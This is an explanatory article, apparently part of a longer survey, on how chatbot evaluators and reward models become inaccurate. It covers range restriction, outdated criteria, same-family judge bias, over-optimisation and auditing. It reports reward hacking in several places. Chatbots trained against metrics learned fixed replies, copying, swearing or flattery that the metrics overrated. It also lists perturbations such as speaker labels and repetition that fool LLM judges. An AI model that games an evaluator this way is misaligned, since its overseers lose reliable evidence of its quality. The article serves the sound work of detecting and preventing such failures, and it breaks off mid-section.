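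Range restriction and a misleading cue can act together, as Durmus and colleagues found with news summaries. People had rated 16 summarization systems on faithfulness, which means that a summary adds nothing its article doesn't support. The table shows how often each metric ranked the more faithful of two systems higher. The "best systems" scored above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness and copied relatively little.

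| Metric | All pairs of systems | Pairs among the best systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of copied passages | 81.01% | 40.45% |
| FactCC (learned) | 78.87% | 38.26% |
| DAE (learned) | 80.39% | 37.88% |

A narrower range of quality makes pairs harder to rank, but by itself it can only lower accuracy towards chance, which is 50 per cent. Accuracies around 38 per cent mean that the learned metrics usually ranked the better system lower. There were only 16 systems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but copying probably caused much of the problem. When Durmus and colleagues trained a metric to ignore copying, it ranked 59.20 per cent of these pairs correctly. A version of FactCC built on the same pretrained model, Electra, ranked 27.70 per cent correctly.

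If the correlation falls no more than the formula predicts, the fall is not evidence that the evaluator has got worse. The evaluator may still be too inaccurate to choose between two chatbots of similar quality, which is often why people run it.

### Rated qualities that go out of date

Raters score the qualities that their guidelines name, which are usually the ones that chatbots of the time lack. Once every chatbot has these qualities, an evaluator can score them perfectly and still not help anyone choose between chatbots. Mehri and colleagues note that training ratings are specific to one version of a dialogue system, and that a new version may need new ratings. They also point out that a low correlation between the evaluator's scores and the raters' scores can mean that the two are measuring different things.

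Mendonça and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2024, with models that are now old. Three annotators found no fluency errors in 100 dialogues by GPT-3.5, but they found 12 dialogues that contradicted themselves or were otherwise incoherent. GPT-4 was poor at finding these, and its correlation with the human coherence labels was between 0.17 and 0.25 under three prompting methods. In one dialogue that it missed, a speaker plans to move back to their home country and then says that the two friends won't be in different countries. The annotators gave this dialogue an overall score of 2 out of 5, and GPT-4 gave it a 5.

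When a fault is this rare, correlation can be misleading, and counting how many of the faults an evaluator finds is more informative. With the team's own prompt, GPT-4 flagged six dialogues as incoherent, including two of the 12 incoherent dialogues. GPT-3.5 correctly flagged one and missed the other 11. It still had the higher correlation, 0.27 against GPT-4's 0.17, because it raised no false alarms.

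Overall scores also agreed less with human ratings than they had on older data. LLM-Eval, the single-prompt method, had reached a correlation of 0.71 on FED, a benchmark with older chatbots such as Mitsuku, but a GPT-4 version reached only 0.38 on the GPT-3.5 dialogues. By the formula above, range restriction could explain the whole drop if the ratings had about 41 per cent of their former spread. This estimate is rough at best, because the 0.38 is a rank correlation and the two versions of LLM-Eval used different language models.

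The same researchers then built *Soda-Eval* to provide more suitable data. They first examined 100 of the GPT-3.5 dialogues by hand and compared the faults with those an earlier study had found in pre-2022 chatbots.

| Fault | Chatbots from before 2022 | GPT-3.5 dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 71% |
| Irrelevant | 48% | 0% |
| Incoherent | 15% | 14% |
| Lacking common sense | 28% | 12% |
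| Not fluent | 1% | 0% |

Irrelevance was the most common fault in the older chatbots' dialogues but was absent from GPT-3.5's, while incoherence was about as common in both. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of its dialogues, whereas the older chatbots talked to people.

The researchers next had GPT-4 list the faults in 122,648 responses from 10,000 dialogues and rate each response from 1 to 5. About 81 per cent of the responses got a 5. Annotators who checked a sample accepted 86 per cent of GPT-4's decisions about faults. On another sample, GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.73 with the average human rating, about the same as the 0.75 for individual annotators. The table uses Spearman correlation to compare several evaluators on this collection and on FED.

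| Evaluator | FED, human ratings | *Soda-Eval*, GPT-4 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Phi-3-mini, prompted | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on *Soda-Eval* | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Phi-3-mini, fine-tuned on *Soda-Eval* | 0.49 | 0.59 |

All three prompted judges did better on the older chatbots. After fine-tuning on the newer responses, they did better on the newer ones. The right-hand column overstates this gain, because GPT-4 supplied the ratings for both training and testing. On FED, where people supplied the ratings, fine-tuning improved Phi-3-mini slightly and made Llama 3 worse.

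A new list of qualities will eventually become outdated too. *Soda-Eval* acknowledges that its list of faults fits GPT-3.5 and may not fit later chatbots. The ten qualities in the twelfth DSTC were another attempt to catch up with newer chatbots. The usual sign of an outdated list is that nearly every response gets full marks on it while users and raters complain about problems it doesn't cover.

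### Answers that the evaluator cannot check

Evaluators miss some of the faults they check for because finding them takes knowledge or reasoning the evaluators lack. For example, an evaluator that doesn't know the facts can't tell a fluent false answer from a true one. In *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to score replies to questions with only one right answer, without giving it the facts. When one speaker asked which part of Japan the film director Hayao Miyazaki comes from, the correct reply, Tokyo, scored 0.9 for consistency, while "He is from Taipei, Taiwan" scored 1.0.

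*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) measured this weakness on harder material, using 350 pairs of answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, and only one was correct. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. A judge that chose an answer at random and stuck to it in both orders would score 50 per cent. GPT-4o scored 50.86 per cent with a plain prompt and 56.57 per cent with a prompt that had it work out its own answer first. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 80.86 per cent with the second prompt.

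How well a model judged depended largely on how well it could solve the problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 64.57 per cent of them and judged 64.29 per cent of the pairs correctly. The two scores differed more within individual subjects. GPT-4o scored 75.00 per cent at judging mathematics and 58.93 per cent at solving it, but 59.52 per cent at judging code and 73.81 per cent at writing it. These problems are not conversations, but people do ask chatbots such questions.

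GPT-4o wrote all of these answers, so even a score as high as o3-mini's means only that a judge can check a chatbot from 2024. To find out whether the judge can check a current chatbot, its owner would have to rebuild the pairs with that chatbot's answers.

A judge doesn't have to be larger than the chatbot it evaluates. Tan and colleagues also tested reward models, which are trained on people's preferences to score answers. One built on Llama 3.1 8B got 62.29 per cent, compared with 40.86 per cent for the ordinary Llama model and 56.57 per cent for GPT-4o judging its own answers. Specialized training can evidently make up for some lack of general ability.

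A judge far stronger than the chatbot is not always reliable either. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot, built on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, that answers students' questions about policy. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored its replies from 0 to 2. For groundedness, or whether the retrieved policy text supported the reply, the averages were nearly the same, at 1.67 from GPT-5.4 and 1.63 from the human raters. For correctness, GPT-5.4 was more lenient, averaging 1.44 while the human raters averaged 1.24. Agreement on individual replies, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.400 for groundedness and only 0.144 for correctness. One possible reason is that the judge could see the retrieved text, but a reply can follow that text and still be wrong if the chatbot retrieved the wrong passage.

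Giving an LLM judge a good reference answer often helps. *RAVEL* (2026) removed parts of a judge's set-up one at a time and compared its preferences with people's on writing tasks. The reference text mattered most. Without it, the judge agreed with people on only 56 per cent of pairs when the task was to write a complete text. In dialogue, using a reference seems to bring back the one-to-many problem, which led researchers to give up ADEM's reference reply. But a question about a deadline has only one right answer, even if it can be phrased many ways, so a judge can use a checked fact where it couldn't use a reference reply. *No Free Labels* provides data for testing this, with human labels for whether chatbots' answers to business questions are correct, including some answers from the second turn of a conversation.

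Expert subjects are especially difficult to evaluate. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that automatic grades for a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from the human examiners' assessments. A few human labels can correct some of a judge's errors, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

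The evaluator is sometimes right when it disagrees with annotators about a fact. Mendonça and colleagues found that GPT-4 had marked down a dialogue because a speaker wants to patent a catalytic converter they have invented, although catalytic converters already exist. The annotators had not taken that into account. Someone should look up the answer before blaming the evaluator for this kind of disagreement.

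### Errors and preferences shared within a model family

An LLM judge built on the same model as the chatbot it scores, or on a close relative, may favour the chatbot's way of writing or accept its errors because the judge would have made them too. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), reviewing earlier research, reports that judges recognize and favour text they generated. Later work linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, and not only to the judge's model family. If so, switching to a judge from another company may not remove the preference, since models trained on similar text could find the same replies familiar.

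A judge that scores related chatbots higher is not necessarily biased, because those chatbots may be better. Suppose that people give chatbot A an average of 4.2 and chatbot B 3.8, while a judge from A's family gives them 4.6 and 3.9. The judge rates A 0.7 points above B, which is 0.3 more than the gap in the human ratings. A second judge, unrelated to either chatbot, gives 4.5 and 3.9, which exceeds the human gap by 0.2, perhaps because both judges give higher scores to longer replies and A's are longer. That leaves 0.1 of the first judge's 0.7-point gap that may be due to the family connection.

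Tan and colleagues provide evidence of shared errors by rebuilding JudgeBench with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both answers in a pair still came from the same model, so favouritism towards one model could not affect the results.

| Judge | Accuracy on GPT-4o's answers | Accuracy on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude's answers were harder to judge in general. GPT-4o scored 2.7 points lower on them, and Claude scored 19.5 points lower. The 16.8-point difference combines each judge's disadvantage on its own answers. With 350 and 270 pairs, its margin of error is about 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The selection of questions probably explains some of it, because the benchmark included a question only if the model had answered it both correctly and incorrectly on different attempts, which selects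 for questions that are difficult for that model. But a judge from the chatbot's own family is likely to have the same trouble in practice, and to be least useful on the questions that the chatbot gets wrong.

Reference ratings written by a language model can also favour related models. In *Soda-Eval*, before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 matched GPT-4's engagement ratings better than the other models did, and the paper suggests this is because the two had similar training data.

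Using several judges from different families is a common remedy. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* mentions a study in which a panel of small judges from different families tracked human raters better than one large judge. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Cao and colleagues asked judges to compare answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, as well as overall. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons, on average over 19 judges. (The figure leaves out two judges whose attribute verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers.)

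Much of the judges' agreement may be correct. Seven human raters also agreed on most attributes in a small set of disputed cases. The judges agreed less on factual accuracy, with 64.2 per cent agreement when their overall choices differed. But if the judges have learned the same mistake, as the metrics that favoured Mistral may have done, a second judge's agreement adds less independent evidence than a second human rater's would.

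### Telling the causes apart

The tests below need human ratings of some new responses, and most also need the old rated responses for comparison. The spread of quality is worth checking first, because a narrower spread (range restriction) lowers the correlation with human ratings even when the evaluator's accuracy hasn't changed. The other causes then need to account only for the rest of the drop.

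| Cause | Visible sign | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|
| A cue no longer goes with quality | The evaluator's scores follow length, copied wording or another feature more closely than human scores do | Change only that feature and rescore, or compare responses that match on it |
| Chatbots differ less in quality | Human scores bunch together, but the evaluator's typical error stays the same size | Pick old responses with the same distribution of human scores as the new ones; their correlation should be about as low |
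| The rated qualities are out of date | Nearly every response gets full marks, while raters complain about other faults | Ask people to mark any fault they notice, then count how many the evaluator's criteria cover |
| The evaluator cannot tell whether an answer is right | Plausible false answers get high scores, especially on hard questions | Give the evaluator a checked answer and see whether its agreement with people recovers |
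| The evaluator and chatbot share a model family | The evaluator overrates related chatbots, or misses their errors, more than it does with others | Have a judge from another family score the same responses, and compare both judges with people |

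## What happens when chatbots are optimised against the evaluator

An evaluator can become less accurate because developers use it. Suppose a team builds twenty versions of a chatbot, keeps the one with the highest average score, and repeats this every month. Some of the winners are better chatbots, and others have a style that the evaluator overrates. After a few rounds, the chatbot's responses contain more of that style than anything in the evaluator's training data. This distribution shift is towards the responses that the evaluator gets wrong. Training a chatbot directly on the scores causes the same shift faster. *JudgeProfile*'s judges and the metrics in the dialogue challenges were tested on chatbots that nobody had optimised against them, so those tests are weak evidence of how accurate an evaluator is under optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that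 an optimised chatbot can give repetitive, wordy or exaggerated replies that score well but that people judge poorly.

### Selection raises the error as well as the quality

In an invented example, a chatbot's replies have an average quality of 5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The evaluator's score equals the quality plus an error, which averages zero, has a standard deviation of 0.8 and is unrelated to quality. Quality and error are both normally distributed, and the correlation between score and quality is 0.6. The chatbot writes $n$ replies to each message, and the user sees only the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-$n$ sampling.

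Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case. With quality $q$, error $e$ and score $s$, the expected quality of a reply with a given score is

$$E[q \mid s] = E[q] + (s - E[q])\,\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

The fraction here is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.64) = 0.36, so when selection raises the score by one point, quality rises by 0.36 and the error by 0.64.

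The right half of the table adds a rare fault. One reply in 100 flatters the user so heavily that its quality is only 2, but the evaluator gives it a 10.

| Replies to choose from | Score | Quality | Score, with the fault | Quality, with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 4.97 |
| 4 | 6.03 | 5.37 | 6.19 | 5.24 |
| 16 | 6.77 | 5.64 | 7.25 | 5.10 |
| 100 | 7.51 | 5.90 | 9.09 | 3.43 |

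If the evaluator makes only ordinary errors, picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set always improves quality, although the score exaggerates the gain. If the evaluator overrates flattery, quality peaks early and then collapses as the set grows, even though the score keeps rising. A set of 100 replies has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one flattering reply, and a flattering reply always gets the highest score.

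When an evaluator is used to choose between versions of a chatbot, its random errors mostly cancel in an average over thousands of replies, but a bias towards one version's style remains. The winner is therefore likely to be a version that benefits from such a bias.

### What search and training found in dialogue metrics

In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) carried out an extreme form of best-of-$n$ by searching about 470,000 tweets for the reply that ADEM scored highest in each conversation. Human raters had given every original reply an average of at least 4 out of 5, but ADEM's scores for these replies averaged only 2.75. Its scores for the replies chosen from the full set of tweets averaged 3.93. Annotators gave ADEM's highest-scoring replies for 250 samples an average of 1.9 out of 5.

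In one conversation, a speaker is getting over a cold. ADEM gave 2.9 to the original reply, which was a wish that the cold clears up soon, and people gave it 5. ADEM gave 3.9 to a reply offering something autographed, and people gave it 1.

The tweets came from customer service conversations, so they may often have included no good reply. Sai and colleagues also don't report ratings for random tweets, which would show whether ADEM's choices were better than chance. But a chatbot trained on ADEM's scores wouldn't have needed the tweets to score well, because the stock reply "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the original reply in 86.93 per cent of cases.

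In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) trained the chatbot Blenderbot to score highly on learned metrics. They had it reply to a conversation, scored the reply with a metric, and adjusted Blenderbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Each run had 15 rounds of 500 updates. They tried six metrics on three datasets, ran each combination ten times and examined the run with the highest score.

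In each of these runs, Blenderbot ended up with a degenerate strategy. It gave the same reply to everything, copied the conversation, or filled a fixed template with words from the conversation. The table shows average scores on PersonaChat.

| Metric | Blenderbot before training | Human replies | Strategy after training | What the strategy produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval | 0.847 | 0.927 | 0.977 | A fixed reply about loving music |
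| USR, language model | 0.185 | 0.267 | 0.852 | A fixed reply about being a stay-at-home mother |
| USR, combined | 6.797 | 7.512 | 7.542 | The conversation, copied |
| ATT | 0.0006 | 0.0024 | 0.813 | Exclamation marks, asterisks and swearing |
| MAUDE | 0.844 | 0.951 | 0.933 | Fixed questions about work and free time |
| Blender language model | 0.070 | 0.153 | 0.250 | A fixed question about spare time |

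All six scores rose, and five ended above the score for human replies. Crowd workers rated 600 to 800 ordinary replies per dataset, with three workers for each reply. On PersonaChat, the retrieval version of USR had a correlation of 0.605 with their ratings, higher than any other metric, but it also gave a near-perfect score to a chatbot that only talked about music.

The crowd workers rated replies from people and ordinary chatbots, but not the degenerate ones. A string of swear words is obviously a bad reply, but some of the fixed replies are harder to recognise as bad. One from the dataset of emotional conversations expresses sympathy and asks what happened, which suits many sad stories. A rater who saw it once might well give it full marks, and would notice the problem only after seeing it several times. Counting how often a chatbot repeats itself is an easy way to catch this.

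The experiment was also harsher than normal training, because it rewarded the chatbot only for its score on the metric. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour.

Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, extended this kind of test to LLM judges. They altered or replaced good replies in 20 ways and counted how often the evaluator failed to prefer the original. Some changes put a speaker label such as "teacher:" in front of the reply, and others repeated the previous line of the conversation. The table gives results for DailyDialog, with correlations reported as Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings.

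| Evaluator | Correlation with human ratings | Fooled by speaker labels | Fooled by repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval (small trained model) | 0.349 | 7% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.488 | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.562 | 27% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.526 | 3% | 5% |

A direct score is the whole number the judge writes. A weighted score is the average of the numbers from 1 to 5, each counted in proportion to the probability the model gives it. GPT-4o agreed with people slightly better when it scored directly, but speaker labels fooled it nine times as often. Vasselli and colleagues attribute this to ties, since two similar replies often get the same whole-number score.

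The weighted version is the safer choice for selecting replies, although its correlation is lower. Its rates of 3 and 5 per cent don't guarantee that it will withstand training, because the 20 alterations came from a fixed list. Training, as in the Blenderbot experiment, searches for whatever raises the particular evaluator's scores.

### Reward models and the over-optimisation curve

Most chatbot developers train against an evaluator on purpose, with a reward model's scores as the training signal. They usually fit the reward model to pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer, using the Bradley–Terry model:

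$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, or rewards, of the two responses. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher rewards. Continuing this for too long leads to over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising while the quality people see stops improving or falls.

Tracking the effects of optimisation from start to finish with human raters would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They called its score the gold reward and used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold rewards.

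They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which indicates how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from where it started. For best-of-$n$, it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The second formula is for reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the damage builds up. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the gain would peak at 1.0 with about 148 candidates. Choosing from 10,000 candidates would reduce it to 0.81.

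Gao and colleagues attribute the $\alpha$ part of the shortfall between proxy and gold reward mainly to ordinary selection of errors, as in the left half of the flattery table. They attribute most of the later decline to responses unlike the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

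The best-of-$n$ formula is unusually well supported for a fitted curve. Gao and colleagues chose it from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. The main weakness is that the gold reward comes from another model, and a proxy may well share some mistakes with that model that it wouldn't share with people. The prompts were also single instructions rather than conversations.

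Some newer training methods learn from preferences without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far more preference data can raise the peak. In their theoretical model, the average gain $\Delta$ in true reward cannot exceed

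$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ passes $\log(1 + 2pM)$, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and may exploit the proxy's errors.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences, and $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000. The peak reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40 per cent when the amount of data increases 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

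### What refreshing the reward model gains

If the trouble is that the chatbot has moved away from the reward model's training data, the obvious remedy is to collect preferences on its current responses and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. Suppose that $k$ reward models in turn each cover a distance of $d/k$, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ every time. Adding up the $k$ gains gives

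$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

Refreshing therefore adds $\beta d \log k$. Going from one reward model to two adds as much as going from two to four, so returns diminish quickly. The $\alpha$ term doesn't change, so refreshing doesn't remove the ordinary selection of errors.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested refreshing the evaluator over four rounds. In each round, they collected preferences on the latest chatbot's responses to 1,000 instructions, again using a 7-billion-parameter model in place of people. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence, though some over-optimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

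Training the reward model on preference comparisons from all rounds worked best. Training it on only the latest 1,000 comparisons worked less well but still clearly beat training it on the first round, so the benefit didn't come just from having more data. However, the first round may have been easy to beat, because 1,000 comparisons is fewer than Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models needed to be useful.

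Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the original chatbot in each round was the most reliable approach. When they continued from the latest chatbot instead, it often failed to recover if it was already over-optimised, even with a newer reward model.

Because new preferences are expensive to collect, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current chatbot is more likely to produce. They tested two models on both a chatbot task and a summarisation task. After two rounds of retraining, the share of these models' responses that beat a reference answer, as judged by another reward model, rose by about 3 percentage points on the chatbot task and by 9 to 11 points on summarisation.

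Much of the gain probably did not come from the reweighting. Ackermann and colleagues also changed the penalty to keep the chatbot close to its most recent version instead of the original. In a single comparison on summaries, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7. They also flattened the weights so strongly that a pair of responses a million times more likely under the current chatbot would get less than 2 per cent more weight.

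Other researchers update the reward model continually during training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that adapting the reward model to the chatbot's current responses sped up training and improved results on a separate test set. *CoRe* (2026) applies a similar idea to video generation.

However, an update needs an outside source of truth. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an evaluator and a chatbot that adapt only to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. In the flattery example, a reward model retrained on its own scores would again learn to give flattery a 10. Human preferences on the new responses would correct it, unless the raters also like flattery.

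### Two safeguards and their costs

**It helps to keep a separate evaluator that plays no part in training or selection.** *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends testing a trained model with independent checks as well as the reward model used to train it. If the working evaluator's scores keep rising while the separate evaluator's scores level off or fall, it is time to stop optimising and collect human ratings. This signal would have caught the flattery unless the second evaluator had overrated it too. The two evaluators should therefore be trained on different ratings and, if possible, use different underlying models. Even then, they may share mistakes, as a panel of LLM judges may.

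The main drawback of a second evaluator is that it needs its own set of ratings. Splitting 20,000 comparisons evenly would leave 10,000 for each evaluator, well above Gao and colleagues' threshold of 2,000. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, halving the data lowers the limit on the gain by only a few per cent, unless very few of the comparisons are relevant to a given prompt.

The harder part is limiting how the separate evaluator is used. A team can use it occasionally to check for problems, but a team that uses its scores to choose the next release from twenty versions starts selecting for that evaluator's errors too, and then needs a new separate evaluator.

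People should rate the highest-scoring responses, because a random sample is likely to miss rare faults. In the flattery example, 20 random replies would have an 82 per cent chance of containing no flattery, while the 20 highest-scoring replies out of 2,000 would probably all be flattering. Raters should see these mixed with ordinary replies, with the scores hidden, and should see several from the same chatbot so that they can notice repetition. If three people rate each of 200 replies, every version checked needs 600 ratings before release.

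Because the sample contains only replies with high scores, these ratings can't be used to estimate the chatbot's average quality, and they will make almost any evaluator seem to score too high. Even without the flattery, a reply with a score of 7.5 had an expected quality of only 5.9. The team should worry when the gap between scores and ratings is clearly larger than the evaluator's ordinary errors would produce.

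## Checking the evaluator while it is in use

Having people rate the highest-scoring replies helps to find faults in the evaluator that a chatbot has learned to exploit, but measuring how often the evaluator agrees with people on ordinary traffic requires regularly sampling current responses and collecting fresh human ratings. Because ratings are expensive, it makes sense to first use signals that cost almost nothing to decide when and where to collect them.

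### Warnings that need no new ratings

The simplest signal is a change in the evaluator's scores. Suppose that 70 per cent of last quarter's responses scored 4 or lower, but only 55 per cent of this week's did. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap of this kind over all possible cut-offs:

$$D = \max_z \lvert F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z) \rvert$$

Here $F(z)$ is the share of responses that score $z$ or lower. With $n$ old and $n$ new responses, the gap is significant at the 5 per cent level when it exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. This threshold is 8.6 percentage points with 500 responses in each set and 0.9 points with 50,000, so on a busy service the test will flag trivial changes unless the team also sets a minimum gap worth investigating. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the same objection, that these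 tests can detect a change in the data even when the model performs as well as before.

Even a large gap between average scores can have several causes. The average may rise because the chatbot improved, because users changed topics, or because the new chatbot gives responses that the evaluator overrates, such as chicken recipes. The evaluator may also have changed. *Who Drifted* proposes checking for this by rescoring an anchor set of old responses.

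Another signal is how accurately a classifier can tell old responses from new ones. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) describe training the classifier on half of each set and testing it on the rest. With equal numbers of old and new responses, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. On 1,000 test responses, accuracy above about 52.6 per cent is evidence that the two sets differ.

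Almost any new chatbot will trigger this alarm. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on responses from five chatbots, and it identified the right one 97.1 per cent of the time. They also distinguished four sizes of Qwen 2.5 with 59.8 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 25 per cent. High accuracy therefore mostly confirms that the chatbot is new, which the team already knows.

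The classifier is more useful for choosing which responses to rate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that people label the examples it most confidently calls new, so that the team can check how the model does on them. They worked with images, not dialogue. The responses that are easiest to recognise as new also aren't typical, so a bad result on them is a reason to look further, not an estimate of overall accuracy.

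Disagreement among several evaluators is better evidence of a problem, because when two of them give opposite verdicts on a reply, at least one is wrong. Agreement is less reassuring. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine LLM judges 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, and on 29 of these they all chose the same wrong label. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes among $k$ judges as

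$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391 here, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Dialogue evaluators may overlap more or less than this, but a bias that they all share, like the one towards Mistral in the twelfth DSTC, causes no disagreement.

A team can also test the evaluator by altering responses in ways that shouldn't affect their scores. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that reformats, paraphrases, lengthens or shortens a response and checks whether the evaluator's score stays the same. In a small test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only four of ten paraphrased student essays. A changed score shows a fault in the evaluator whatever people think of the response, but the method can't detect an evaluator that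 gives every version the same wrong score.

### Why the warnings cannot settle the question

Suppose a pass/fail evaluator passed 60 per cent of last year's responses. People agreed with 90 per cent of its passes and 80 per cent of its fails, or 86 per cent of its verdicts overall. It now passes 80 per cent of a new chatbot's responses. If its passes and fails are as reliable as before, agreement is 88 per cent. But if the extra 20 percentage points of passes are all friendly recipes that ignore the user's diet, which people would fail, agreement is only 70 per cent, even if the other verdicts are as reliable as before. The evaluator's scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires human ratings.

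Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this for classifiers. Even someone who knew everything about the old data and its labels, and everything about the new data except its labels, could not calculate accuracy on the new data without an assumption that determines what the new labels would be.

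Such assumptions can work well in practice. Garg and colleagues' own method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. The share of new examples below the same threshold is then the predicted error rate. On image and text classification, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method would still miss the chicken recipes if the evaluator were as confident about them as it is about the risotto.

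The warnings cannot detect a change in the human standard alone. If raters begin marking down chatbots that claim to have cooked dinner because of a new guideline, the responses, the evaluator's scores and any statistics calculated from them stay the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a test of this kind on risk decisions, in which changing only the link between cases and outcomes left every warning measure at exactly zero.

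The audit therefore has to happen on schedule even if there has been no warning. A warning is a reason to do it earlier, or to collect extra ratings of the responses that caused it.

### Drawing the audit sample

An audit sample is a fresh sample of current responses that people rate to check the evaluator. Stratified sampling divides the responses into groups, or strata, and draws a set number from each, whereas a simple random sample would consist mostly of typical responses from the most popular chatbot.

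It is useful to divide the dialogues by chatbot version, topic and evaluator score, since the evaluator's errors are likely to vary with all three. A new version may have an unfamiliar style, and some topics require facts that the evaluator lacks. Faulty dialogues that the evaluator overrates will be among those with high scores. Low scores may be so rare that a random sample would contain only a few.

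Grouping responses by version, topic and score band together produces too many groups. Four versions, ten topics and three score bands make 120 groups, so a sample of 300 gives each only two or three ratings. A more practical method is to set quotas for version and score band only, sort the responses in each group by topic, and draw from the sorted list at regular intervals. Taking one response per conversation also helps, because ratings within a conversation tend to be similar and so add less information.

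New chatbots should get a larger share of the human ratings than their share of the responses. Suppose the old chatbot wrote 90,000 of this week's responses and the new one wrote 10,000. The evaluator agrees with people on 88 per cent of the old chatbot's responses and 70 per cent of the new one's. The table shows the 95 per cent margins of error for two ways of dividing 300 ratings between the two chatbots.

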